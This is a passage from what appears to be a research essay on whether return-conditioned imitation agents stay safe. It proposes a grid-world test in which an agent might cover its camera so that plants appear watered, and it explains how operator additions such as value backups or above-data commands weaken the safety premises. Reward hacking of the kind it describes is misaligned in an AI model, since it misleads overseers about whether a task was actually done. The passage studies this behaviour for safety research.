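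A direct test would start with safe demonstrations in a simple grid world where an unwanted shortcut earns a higher reward. For example, an agent rewarded for watered plants might cover its camera so that every plant appears watered. Researchers could then retrain the model on its own runs and count the rounds until the shortcut first appears and until it becomes common. They could compare these counts with those from ordinary reinforcement learning and from training that penalizes KL divergence from the demonstrations.

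The Online Decision Transformer experiments do not answer this question because they mainly measured returns. They also used an unattainable command starting with the first episode, which violates the third premise before retraining begins.

### The cost of keeping the ceiling

Even if the argument for safety is correct, an operator has a reason to give it up. A low ceiling reduces performance, and each method of raising it weakens at least one of the premises:

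| Addition | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|
| Value backups or other stitching | The model reproduces recorded behavior |
| Retraining on the model's own runs | Harmful strategies are absent or rare |
| Commands above the recorded maximum | Commands stay within the data |
| Search or action selection with a critic | Nothing else searches for higher returns |

The gains can be large, as they were with value guidance on AntMaze. A company that needs a robot to cross a maze will not accept a model that almost never reaches the goal just because its behavior is more predictable. Bai and colleagues' work shows that the same pressure exists even in safety research.

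The conflict comes partly from the limit on rare events itself. In the 20-step combination-lock problem, random behavior succeeds about once in a million runs. A user who commands success also allows harmful events to become up to a million times as likely. Commanding a lower return would give better protection, but the model would almost never open the lock.

The fourth premise may also fail without any action by the operator. If the recorded behavior came from people who planned ahead, a large network might learn to plan because planning helps predict what they do. Its plans could then differ from theirs in unfamiliar situations, even though the designer added no search procedure.

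An operator has little reason to add a value function when the recorded behavior is already good enough, as when a delivery robot only needs to match a careful driver. If the recorded behavior falls short, the operator can pay for better demonstrations, which raise the limit on the agent's performance without adding an optimizer. But this works only for tasks that people can already do well enough to demonstrate.
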